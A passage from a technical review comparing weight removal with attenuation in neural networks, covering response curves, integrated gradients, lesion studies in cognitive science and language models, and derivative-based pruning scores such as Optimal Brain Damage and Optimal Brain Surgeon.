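| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The slope of the loss at β = 1 predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.72, but the actual increase is 1.19. For the same weight and input, the slope therefore overstates the damage to the logit by a factor of two and understates the damage to the loss by 40%. The choice of measure also affects where the damage seems to begin. The loss rises as soon as β drops below 1, but the model's top answer changes only at β = 2/3, so the weight has a safety margin of one third of its strength before accuracy falls.

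### The removal effect as a sum of slopes

Write g(β) for the output, or any score computed from it, when the kept fraction is β. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change along the curve is the integral of its slope:

g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(β) dβ

The removal effect is g(0) − g(1), so

removal effect = −∫₀¹ g′(β) dβ

In the worked example, the slope is zero over the lower half of the range and 6 over the upper half, so the integral is 3 and the removal effect is −3. Estimating the removal effect from the slope at β = 1 alone assumes that the slope stays the same as β falls to zero. Evci writes the change to a weight as −εw, where ε is 1 − β, and warns that estimates of the effect of full removal based on derivatives at the trained value can be far off unless the weight is small.

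The slope in β is the ordinary derivative multiplied by the trained weight:

g′(β) = w₀ · ∂Y/∂w, with the derivative taken at w = βw₀

Multiplying the derivative by w₀ can change which weights look important. Suppose an input of 1 passes through weights of 2, 3 and 0.5 in a row, with every unit on, to give an output of 3. The derivatives with respect to the three weights are 1.5, 1 and 6, which makes the smallest weight look by far the most important. Multiplying each derivative by its weight gives a slope in β of 3 for all three, and removing any one of them lowers the output by 3.

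The same identity is the basis of integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output in terms of its input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image and adds up the gradients along the way. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) showed that the identity can fail under the original argument's assumptions, which were only that the function is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, for example, meets both conditions but rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The identity does hold for a chain of finitely many straight pieces, because it holds on each piece and the results add up.

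Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the identity to the language model Llama 3.2 1B in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*. Rounding the model's weights to four bits raised the loss by 0.100. Their path moves all the weights at once and ends at the rounded values instead of zero. The slope at the original weights predicted an increase of only 0.0009. Using the slopes at 32 points along the path gave 0.1026, compared with a measured increase of 0.1024 on the same data. The slope at the starting point was accurate only for tiny steps. Its prediction was within 7% of the real change a thousandth of the way along the path, but by a hundredth of the way the real change was twice the prediction.

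A gap like this is expected when the score is the training loss, because training tends to stop where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss much. The slope at β = 1 is therefore close to zero for most weights, including some whose removal would raise the loss substantially. Pruning scores that rely on this slope alone can underestimate the effect of removing those weights.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding a curvature term, which hardly helped. They conclude that such approximations hold only very close to the original weights, but their measurements suggest that their estimate of the curvature was at fault. If λ is the fraction of the path covered, the measured loss changes all lie within about 8% of the parabola 0.0009λ + 0.099λ². The curvature is therefore nearly constant, and a correct curvature term would have predicted the change well, but theirs was slightly negative.

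### Curves that one of the tests misses

Removal can have no effect at all even though the network uses the weight. Let the inputs again be 2 and 1, and let the network compute

p = ReLU(βx₁) = 2β

y = ReLU(p − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − p) = |2β − 1|

The output is the distance between p and x₂. It is 1 in the original model, falls to 0 at β = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at β = 0. Testing only removal would therefore show no effect on this input, even though halving the weight reduces the output to 0. The integral of the slope over β is also 0, because the slope is 2 over the upper half of the range and −2 over the lower half. The logit curve for a single input can reverse direction like this only if the network has at least two hidden layers. An average over inputs can reverse direction even with one hidden layer, if the weight raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others.

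Slightly weakening a weight can miss an effect that removing it would reveal. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the slope is zero although F would fall from 1 to 0 if x went to zero. If x is proportional to a weight and β is the fraction of that weight remaining, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2β). It stays at 1 until the weight is halved and only then declines. This is a case of saturation, since the original weight is twice as large as it needs to be for an output of 1.

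| Response curve | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | Change predicted from the slope at β = 1 | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 3β | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Threshold: 3·ReLU(2β − 1) + 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −3 |
| V shape: distance between 2β and 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Saturation: 1 − ReLU(1 − 2β) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Removal tests necessity, which is whether the behaviour survives without the weight when all the others keep their trained values. Slight attenuation tests sensitivity, which is how strongly the trained network reacts to a small loss of strength. The two tests can disagree, since saturation can hide the effect of slightly attenuating a necessary weight, and a V-shaped response can include a clear reaction to attenuating a weight whose removal has no effect. If removal does have an effect, then by the integral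 identity the slope must be nonzero somewhere between 0 and 1, though not necessarily near 1.

Removing a single super weight disables a language model, but it is less clear that the model is also sensitive to small changes in these weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) changed candidate super weights and random weights by 0.0001 and compared the effects on the loss. The candidates had 3.39 times the effect on average and 72 times at most, which the paper takes as confirmation of high sensitivity. But the median ratio was only 1.09, so the effects hardly differed in a typical comparison. The candidates were the top five weights in each layer, and some may not have been super weights.

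A stricter definition of an unimportant weight avoids both blind spots. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) count a part of a network's weights as fully unimportant on an input only if ablating it by any amount, partial or full, leaves the output the same. Under this definition, the weight with the V-shaped response is important. Bushnaq et al. sample random amounts during training because it is impossible to test them all.

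In their later work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful ablation amounts. They ablated many parts of the model together, where each part is a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row of numbers). The original model had a loss of 2.71. Completely removing every part with an estimated importance of zero raised the loss to 2.94, while ablating parts by random permitted amounts raised it only to 2.84. Partial ablation was therefore less harmful on average, but after 160 steps of searching, they found amounts that pushed the KL divergence from the original model above 25. The modest damage from removing all of these parts completely therefore did not rule out severe damage from removing them partially.

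### Thresholds and safety margins

Cognitive scientists have long scaled down weights to imitate brain damage, and some of their results show sharp thresholds. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) multiplied all the weights of a recurrent network, except the biases, by a common factor. The network had learned the sequences of actions for making coffee and tea. It failed at coffee only when the factor was below 0.88 and at tea only when it was below 0.49, so the same network's safety margin can differ widely between tasks. In a second network, which named objects from their visual features, accuracy dropped from its highest level to its lowest as the factor fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

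These thresholds are for scaling all the weights at once. A recurrent network compounds that change at every step, so a typical single weight can probably be scaled down much further before errors appear, if removing it causes errors at all.

Measuring a response curve often takes only slightly more computation than removing the weight. Testing β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 needs five altered runs instead of one. If the behaviour works at one value and fails at the next, the experimenter can test the midpoint and keep halving the interval. Seven halvings narrow an interval of width 1 to less than 0.01. Halving finds only one threshold, and a V-shaped curve can have two, so the coarse grid should come first. The grid can still miss a dip narrower than its spacing.

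### What a flat curve leaves open

Noise can make a sloping curve look flat. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) scaled down attention, which is an activation and not a stored weight, in a network that generates images. It reduced attention sinks, positions that attract an unusually large share of the attention, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 of their strength. Neither of two automatic image scores changed significantly at any level, and the paper calls the curves flat. But on one of the scores, the average change went from −0.002 at half strength to −0.030 at full suppression (95% confidence interval −0.120 to 0.029), so a gentle decline would fit these numbers as well as a flat line does.

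Even if the curve is flat, the weight may be unused or other weights may be able to replace it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns against dismissing a component just because ablating it has no effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related point by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and derivative, and ablating either one alone has no effect. No score based on these measurements of the original model can distinguish the two.

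Two weights are enough to show the problem. With an input of 1 and kept fractions α and β for the two weights, let

p = ReLU(α)

q = ReLU(1 − p)

y = p + βq

In the original model, p is 1, q is 0 and y is 1. Scaling down α alone lowers p but raises q by the same amount, so y stays at 1 all the way to α = 0. Scaling down β alone also leaves y at 1, because q is already 0. Both curves are as flat as the curve for a weight from a unit that never switches on. Once α is 0, however, y equals β, so scaling β from 1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, while the unused weight's curve stays flat.

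## Experiments that compare removal with attenuation

Very few studies have both removed and attenuated weights in the same trained network. The most direct comparison uses image classifiers. Most of the others come from psychology, where researchers damage small networks to imitate brain injury. Nearly all of these studies change many weights at once, so they provide only indirect evidence about single weights.

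### Scaling a unit's connections in image classifiers

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to find the units that a classifier needs to recognise a given class, such as the digit 3. Their procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Take a unit in the last hidden layer and set its weight to the class's score to zero, leaving every other weight alone.
2. For each image of the class, subtract the original score from the new one. Both are scores before the softmax.
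3. Test whether the average difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Call the unit necessary if the score fell and harmful if it rose.
4. After testing every unit in the layer, move back one layer. For each unit there, remove all of its weights to the necessary units together, and repeat the test.

The experiments test connections in groups because testing every connection separately would take too much computation. The preprint uses a z-test and the published version uses a two-sided t-test, which give almost the same result when there are many images. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, the preprint reports eight relevant units for the digit 3 in the second convolutional layer. In such a layer, a unit is a whole channel and each weight is a filter, a small grid of numbers.

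Ahmad and colleagues then checked whether attenuation identifies the same units as removal. They ran the procedure 1,000 times, drawing β from between b − 0.01 and b + 0.01 and increasing b after every ten runs, from 0.01 up to 0.5. In four larger image classifiers, 98% to 100% of the units identified in at least one run were identified in every run. They concluded that their method is not sensitive to the choice between removal and attenuation.

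This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the last layer, the class's score is a plain weighted sum, so scaling one weight w changes the score on image x by

d(x) = −(1 − β) · w · a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation. The average of d over the images and its standard deviation both contain the factor (1 − β)|w|, which cancels when the t-test divides one by the other. With n images, an average activation ā and a standard deviation s, the result is

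t = −√n · ā/s for a positive weight, and +√n · ā/s for a negative one

This formula contains neither β nor the size of the weight, so the test must select the same last-layer units at every β below 1. The last-layer interventions are also the only ones in the procedure that change a single weight, because each last-layer unit has just one weight to the class's score.

The formula also shows that a unit can count as "necessary" even if its weight is tiny. With 100 images and an average activation half its standard deviation, t has a magnitude of 5, which is highly significant. In a ReLU network, where activations are never negative, any unit that is active often enough counts as necessary if its weight is positive and harmful if its weight is negative.

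In earlier layers, the response need not be linear, so the high recurrence rate does provide some information. It shows that the effect kept the same direction and remained detectable, but not that halving the weights does even roughly half the damage of removing them.

The design also limits what can be learned about single weights because all of a unit's weights to the chosen targets share the same β, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a unit with an activation of 1 feeds two necessary units through weights of 2 and −2, and each of those two units adds its activation to the class's score. As long as both receiving units stay on, removing the first weight lowers the score by 2, removing the second raises it by 2, and removing both leaves it unchanged.

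The runs also never kept more than about half of a weight's original value, so they did not test whether removal agrees with mild attenuation, where saturation can hide an effect.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the selected units matter for accuracy. They ranked the necessary units in each layer by effect and masked a growing share of them, averaging the results over ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell sharply before they had masked 20% of these units, especially in the smaller networks. Half of the necessary units made up at most 3.8% of a network's units on average, so the drop did not simply come from masking most of the network. They describe no comparison with randomly chosen units, which would have made the case stronger.

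They also tried to repair the classifiers by masking harmful units or cutting the connections between harmful and necessary units. They report that this improved predictions for the target class and corrected some errors. But a negative weight that lowers the score for "3" on pictures of a 3 may also keep the network from labeling an 8 as a 3. Their accuracy figures cover one class at a time, so they don't show whether the repaired network gives that label to too many images of other classes.

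### Why psychologists damage neural networks

Cognitive neuropsychologists study which abilities brain damage destroys and which it spares to learn how the healthy mind works. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading problems. KT read every regular word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. Psychologists call such opposite deficits a double dissociation and have traditionally concluded from it that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the mind. That conclusion fails if damage to a single undivided network can produce both deficits.

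The effect of damage may depend on its type as well as its location. Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that this explains the difference between two diseases. People with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of all kinds of objects, while people who have had herpes simplex encephalitis often lose more of their knowledge of animals than of artefacts such as tools. In a network model of this knowledge, removing random connections produced the general loss, and adding noise to the weights produced the greater loss for animals. Lambon Ralph and colleagues described removal as dimming the network's representations and noise as distorting them.

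Guest and colleagues set out to check whether the form of damage has such consistent effects. They argue that if it does, anyone proposing a theory of the disease has to specify which kind of damage in the model corresponds to which kind in the brain; otherwise, this can be left out. Earlier modellers had mostly assumed that the choice made no difference, and many tried only one kind of damage.

### Naming objects and making coffee

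Their first model learned the names, appearance and other properties of 48 objects. To test it, Guest and colleagues gave it an object's visual features and checked whether it activated the right name. They trained 20 networks on each of two sets of object descriptions, one supplied with the model's software and one that they generated from a template in the paper that first described the model. They then damaged every network in four ways:

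- setting between 2.5% and 50% of the connections to zero
- multiplying all the weights by a factor between 0.75 and 0.55
- adding random noise to all the weights
- removing hidden units.

They plotted naming accuracy against the amount of damage and measured the area between the curves for artefacts and animals. In the table, a positive area means that the network named artefacts better than animals after the damage.

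| Damage | Software's training set (95% interval) | Template training set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Scaling all weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |
| Adding noise to weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing hidden units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |

The size of an area depends on the range of damage tested, so the signs are easier to compare across rows than the sizes. Guest and colleagues reproduced the original result with the software's training set. Removing connections impaired performance on animals and artefacts about equally, while noise impaired performance on animals more. With the other training set, removing connections impaired performance on artefacts more. Scaling favoured artefacts with the first training set and animals with the second. Changing the training data therefore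 mattered more than choosing between removal and scaling, and only noise had an effect in the same direction with both sets.

They repeated the test with 20 training sets generated from the same template. Removing connections favoured animals by 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Scaling also favoured animals, by 0.007 on average, but the standard deviation was 0.008, so that result is much less dependable.

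The cause seems to be how the two training sets describe animals. Animals had about 42 features on average in the software's set and about 36 in the other, while artefacts hardly differed. When Guest and colleagues raised the number of animal features in the other set to about the same level, networks trained on it behaved like those trained on the software's set.

They also doubt that removing connections dims anything. Between 43% and 54% of the weights in each matrix were positive, so random removal took away inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling all the weights down is closer to dimming, but it affected animals and artefacts unequally, whereas the dimming account predicts equal effects.

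Their second model chose the actions for making coffee, in 37 steps, or tea, in 20. They trained 12 networks and ran each 500 times per task under five kinds of damage, the four already described plus noise in the activations. Four of the five had the same effects. Mild damage mostly made the networks omit whole subtasks from coffee-making and insert subtasks that didn't belong into tea-making. The two sequences are alike except that only coffee needs cream, so a network that slips from one into the other either skips the cream or adds it. More severe damage disrupted the order of actions within a subtask.

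Scaling the weights was the exception because, below the thresholds given earlier, it caused only omissions, even with tea. Here removal and attenuation did produce different deficits. However, Guest and colleagues removed 5% of the recurrent connections, which carry the network's memory of what it has just done, but scaled every weight in the network except the biases. The different deficits could therefore come from the location of the damage as well as its form. Scaling the same recurrent connections that they removed would have separated these two effects.

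### Misleading results from small networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, report one of the few results for single weights. Their network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It learned to copy its input, but to flip the last three digits when the first four were all 1s or all 0s. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions.

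| Damage | Errors on the 224 rule items | Errors on the 32 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input weight | 1 | 16 |
| Removing a different input weight | 93 | 0 |
| Scaling all the weights | 0 | 31 |

Removing one weight impaired the exceptions and spared the rule, and removing the other did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, and it occurred in a network with no separate parts for rules and exceptions. The two weights were chosen as the strongest examples that could be found, and a typical weight had much less effect. Scaling all the weights in these experiments generally destroyed the exceptions and spared the rule, and it never did the reverse.

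They warn against drawing strong conclusions from such dissociations. Their network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but a few units and connections still had a large influence on the output. The statistical test was also unreliable. Among 10,000 cases with random weights, 85 showed a difference between rule items and exceptions at p < 0.0001, when about one would be expected by chance. The test probably failed because it treats the 256 inputs as independent, although they all pass through the same weights.

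Bullinaria later offered a way to tell whether a network is too small. Let S be the total input to an output unit, and c the part of it that comes through one connection. Their ratio, C = c/S, measures how much the unit depends on that connection. If the connection's weight is scaled by β, the total becomes

S′ = S · (1 − (1 − β)C)

When C is greater than 1, removing the connection reverses the sign of the total, which can switch the output from on to off. Attenuating the connection to a fraction β of its weight does the same if β is below 1 − 1/C. For C = 2, the sign changes when less than half of the weight is left, and for C = 1.25, when less than a fifth is left. If C is below 1, attenuating the connection cannot reverse the sign. Bullinaria found many connections with C well above 1 in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few in one with 100. Avoiding these artefacts could take tens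 or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

The same reasoning explains when removing random connections is equivalent to scaling all of them. Suppose N connections contribute equally to a total, and an experimenter removes each with probability q. On average the total shrinks to 1 − q of its original value, exactly as if every weight had been multiplied by 1 − q. Individual totals vary around that average, with a relative standard deviation of

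√(q / ((1 − q)N))

For q = 0.1, the variation is about 11% with 10 connections and about 1% with 1,000. It is larger when contributions have mixed signs, because they partly cancel in the total. Bullinaria therefore recommends scaling as a smoother substitute for random removal when a large network would take too much computation. The equivalence applies to random sets of connections, so it gives no reason to expect that removing one chosen weight has a similar effect to attenuating it.

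Bullinaria, reviewing earlier experiments with Chater, reports that removing units, removing connections, scaling weights and adding noise all led to similar deficits in larger networks. Regular and frequent items survived best, and the apparent double dissociations disappeared. But they returned in a network with 100 hidden units when Bullinaria showed it the irregular items about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Light damage then mostly destroyed the regular items, while heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. So even a large network can give inconsistent results, and a comparison at only one level of damage can be misleading. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) also reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route from input to output.

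### Recent work on language models

Studies that vary β for one weight at a time are still rare. Most recent work that damages language models varies the severity by changing the number of weights or units damaged. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), for example, ranks units by their contribution to a symptom and disables a growing percentage of them. It compares two ways of disabling units, setting their output to zero and overwriting their weights with random values, but neither is attenuation.

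Roll and colleagues zeroed a random share s of the weights in a component. They did not multiply the remaining weights by 1/(1 − s), which would have kept the average contribution the same, because they didn't want to amplify those weights. Zeroing 30% of the weights therefore also reduces the average contribution to 70%, so the damage combines the loss of particular connections with a general weakening. Scaling every weight by 0.7 would produce the weakening alone, and comparing the two would show how much damage the loss of particular connections adds.

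Other researchers prefer noise because it causes a gradual decline. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) multiplies each weight by its own random factor. The paper objects to pruning partly because removal cannot be reversed during a single run of the model, though restoring the saved weights reverses it afterwards. It acknowledges that repeating the study with other kinds of damage would strengthen the findings.

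*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared several ways of lesioning a model. Noise reproduced the errors of people with aphasia to within two standard deviations in 99.9% of cases, compared with 91.1% for zeroing and 84.6% for another all-or-nothing method, called ablation in the paper. Exact matches were much rarer, at 36.5% for noise and 6.7% for zeroing. Zeroing tended to produce two separate clusters of outcomes, and its results varied more between random seeds. These are good reasons to use noise to imitate patients, but noise is harder to interpret when the aim is to find out what a weight does, because it strengthens some weights while weakening others.

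*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) provides the clearest recent example of removal and a milder change giving different results. It studied networks that had begun to generalise long after memorising their training examples, and tested directions in weight space, which are fixed patterns of changes across many weights. Removing two particular directions from the attention weights lowered accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, depending on the stage of training, while removing random pairs of directions had practically no effect. But moving the weights slightly along the first of the two directions, without removing it, hardly changed the output (the KL divergence was at most about 0.00005).

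## Estimating the effect of removal without re-running the model

Testing weights one at a time takes too long in a language model. A single run needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. For a model with 8 billion weights and a test text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take 1.6 seconds on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ a second. Testing the removal of every weight in turn would take that processor about 400 years.

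The same processor could compute the gradient in about five seconds. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. Most methods for estimating the effect of removal use these derivatives, and some also use second derivatives. Evci timed both kinds of estimate on a laptop, for every weight of a small digit classifier and 1,000 images. The first derivatives took 0.09 seconds and the second derivatives about half a second. In large transformers, the extra computation and memory needed for even the gradient are a burden, according to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026).

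### The Taylor expansion of the loss

Suppose every weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ. The Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss L as

ΔL = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ, and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. The table of all the hᵢⱼ is the Hessian matrix, H. Removing a single weight w means setting its δ to −w and every other δ to zero, so

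ΔL ≈ −w·g + ½h·w²

where h is that weight's own entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. The first term extends the response curve from β = 1 to β = 0 as a straight line, and the second adds the curvature at β = 1.

Neither term reflects what happens further along the curve. In the earlier threshold example, a hidden unit switches off once the weight falls from its trained value of 1 to 0.5. At the trained value, g is −0.72 and h is 3.78.

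| Estimate | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| First-order term, −w·g | 0.72 |
| Second-order term, ½h·w² | 1.89 |
| Both terms | 2.61 |
| Actual rise | 1.19 |

Adding the curvature term makes the estimate worse here because both derivatives are computed with the hidden unit on, and the unit turns off before β reaches 0. If it had stayed on, the loss would have risen by 3.89, and the estimate with both terms would have been the closest of the three.

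### Weight times gradient

The simplest score is the first-order term, −w·g. If it is positive, removing the weight should raise the loss. Its absolute value is the basis of SNIP (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2019), a method for pruning networks before training. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) uses the SNIP score on trained models that follow instructions about images. It computes |w·g| for each example and then averages.

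The order of averaging and taking the absolute value matters because scores of opposite sign cancel in a signed average, just as measured loss changes do. By the end of training, the signed average over the training data is close to zero for most weights, but the average absolute value can still identify weights that matter on individual inputs.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, prove that w·g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. This derivative equals the slope in β at the trained value, so the rescaling of ReLU units described earlier does not change the score. The rescaling also leaves ½h·w² unchanged, because multiplying a weight by c divides its h by c². A score based on the weight's size alone does change under this rescaling.

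A first-order score misses any weight whose response curve is flat near β = 1. *Hyperflux* (2025) warns that pruning by such a score risks removing critical features. It instead removes the weight first, then uses the slope of the response curve at β = 0 to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight grew back.

The slope at β = 0 can also miss an effect. In the threshold example, this slope is zero, so the new estimate predicts no change, although removing the weight lowers the output by 3. In the earlier saturation example, the slope is 2, so the estimate detects the effect but predicts a drop of 2 when the real drop is 1.

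### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first-order term and kept the curvature. Their score for removing a weight is

saliency = ½h·w²

They needed three assumptions to get from the full expansion to this formula:

- The Hessian is diagonal, so the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects.
- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so the gradient is zero.
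- The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

They made the first assumption because the Hessian is so large. It had about 6.5 million entries for their network of about 2,600 parameters, and would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion weights. The diagonal has only one entry per weight, and computing it takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The entry for a weight from unit k to unit j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to unit j's summed input, multiplied by the square of unit k's activation and averaged over the training examples. The program computes the second derivatives from the last layer back to the first, as it does the gradient. If several connections share a weight, it adds their entries.

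The second assumption, that the network is at a minimum of the loss, makes every saliency zero or positive, because no small change can lower the loss there. The score therefore can't identify a weight whose removal would lower the loss. In Evci's classifier, about a third of the removals did lower it, so the assumption can be far from true.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on their digit classifier, which had 2,578 free parameters. They deleted parameters in order of saliency and compared the measured loss with the loss predicted by adding up the deleted parameters' saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the measured loss rose above the prediction.

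They gave two reasons. First, the formula leaves out interactions between deleted parameters, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from about 5,000 for 100 deletions to about 320,000 for 800. Second, the later deletions involve larger parameters, for which the higher-order terms matter more.

The saliencies were still useful for choosing what to delete. Deleting the lowest-saliency parameters first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest parameters first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters with almost no drop in performance. But the test compared only totals, so it doesn't show how accurate the saliency was for any single parameter. Overestimates for some parameters could have cancelled underestimates for others.

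They also charted the saliencies of an earlier network with 10,000 parameters and found that several large groups of parameters were expendable. Removing an entire layer halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. Even a perfect estimate of the change in loss would not have predicted the improvement in accuracy.

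### Letting the other weights readjust

In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replaced the diagonal assumption with a method they called Optimal Brain Surgeon. It removes one weight and moves all the others to wherever they best make up for the loss. They kept the other two assumptions, so the problem is to minimise

½ δᵀHδ, subject to δ_q = −w_q

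where δ is the list of changes to all the weights and w_q is the weight to remove. A Lagrange multiplier λ brings the condition into the formula:

½ δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where e_q is a list with 1 in position q and 0 everywhere else. The condition then requires λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting this gives the best changes and their cost:

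δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

saliency = w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Two weights are enough to show the difference from Optimal Brain Damage. Suppose an output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the loss is half the average squared error, and both trained weights are 1. Each input has an average square of 1, and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.9, so the two inputs nearly duplicate each other. The Hessian and its inverse are then

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

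H⁻¹ = [[5.26, −4.74], [−4.74, 5.26]]

| Change | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove w₁ and hold w₂ at 1 | ½ · 1 · 1² = 0.5 |
| Remove w₁ and raise w₂ to 1.9 | 1²/(2 · 5.26) = 0.095 |
| Remove both | ½ · (1 + 1 + 2 · 0.9) = 1.9 |

Removing w₁ alone raises the loss by 0.5. Raising w₂ by 0.9 to compensate reduces that increase by 81%, to 0.095, because x₂ carries most of the same information as x₁. The gap between 0.5 and 0.095 therefore measures how replaceable the weight is. In general, the increase without compensation divided by the increase with it is h·[H⁻¹]_qq, which is 5.26 here. A ratio of 1 means that adjusting the other weights does not help.

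Removing both weights increases the loss by 1.9, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect. If the average of x₁x₂ were −0.9 instead, removing either weight alone would still increase the loss by 0.5, but removing both would increase it by only 0.1. In that case the two contributions mostly cancel, and removing only one weight leaves nothing to offset the other's contribution.

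Optimal Brain Surgeon thus estimates the effect of removing a weight and adjusting the others to compensate, whereas the removal experiment keeps every other weight at its trained value. A low score means that the network could do without the weight after this adjustment, but the network may still need it if the other weights stay the same. Under the same quadratic approximation, the score can never be higher than the Optimal Brain Damage score, because the best adjustment is at least as good as leaving the other weights unchanged.

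Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they studied. In one test, they trained a network with nine weights, including biases, to compute "exclusive or". The smallest weight, the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score and the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon score were three different weights. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after either of the first two was deleted, but after the third was deleted, the calculated adjustments to the remaining weights did so without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting points, the other two methods sometimes selected the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

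The hard part is computing H⁻¹. Hassibi and Stork approximated the Hessian by an average of products of first derivatives, so they could update the inverse one training example at a time. With P examples and n weights, the computation grows as P·n², which was practical for networks of a few thousand weights but is infeasible for billions.

Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT (2023) adapts the method to language models by treating each layer separately. *OBS-Diff* (2025) explains that the layer-wise version replaces the whole model's loss with the squared change in one layer's output. Each row of the weight matrix then becomes a separate problem, and the Hessian is 2XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs. All the rows share this Hessian, which has only about 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs. The program still has to update the inverse Hessian after each removal, so SparseGPT fixes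 the order of removal in advance. *ROSE* (2026) describes how this lets it compute the necessary information beforehand.

This version makes all three of the original assumptions easier to satisfy. The squared change in a linear layer's output is exactly quadratic, it starts at its minimum of zero, and the method no longer needs a diagonal Hessian. But the score measures the disturbance to only one layer's output, and later layers may dampen a large disturbance or amplify a small one.

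### Tests against real removals

Evci compared estimated effects with the measured effects of removing each of the 200 weights in the first layer of the digit classifier, one at a time. The first-order score's ranking looked closest to the true one, though Evci judged this from colour charts and did not calculate a correlation. Evci's second-order score also included each weight's interactions with all the other weights, as if all the weights were being removed at once. Its poorer match is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of Optimal Brain Damage, which leaves those interactions out.

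Evci also used the scores to choose groups of weights to remove. Early in training, the scores worked about as well as the measured effects of single removals, but later they did worse and sometimes failed badly. When Evci removed 160 of the 200 weights, ranking them by the absolute value of the score worked better than ranking them by the signed score. Removing the smallest weights worked best most of the time.

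Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, found a clearer advantage for derivatives when they removed weights in 140 small steps and recalculated the scores after each one. In total, they removed 96% to 99% of the weights from three image classifiers. The table gives the absolute change in training loss, averaged over five runs, for each method's best settings.

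| Score | Digit classifier | VGG11 | PreActResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 1.83 | 0.89 | 1.95 |
| First-order term | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| First- and second-order terms | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

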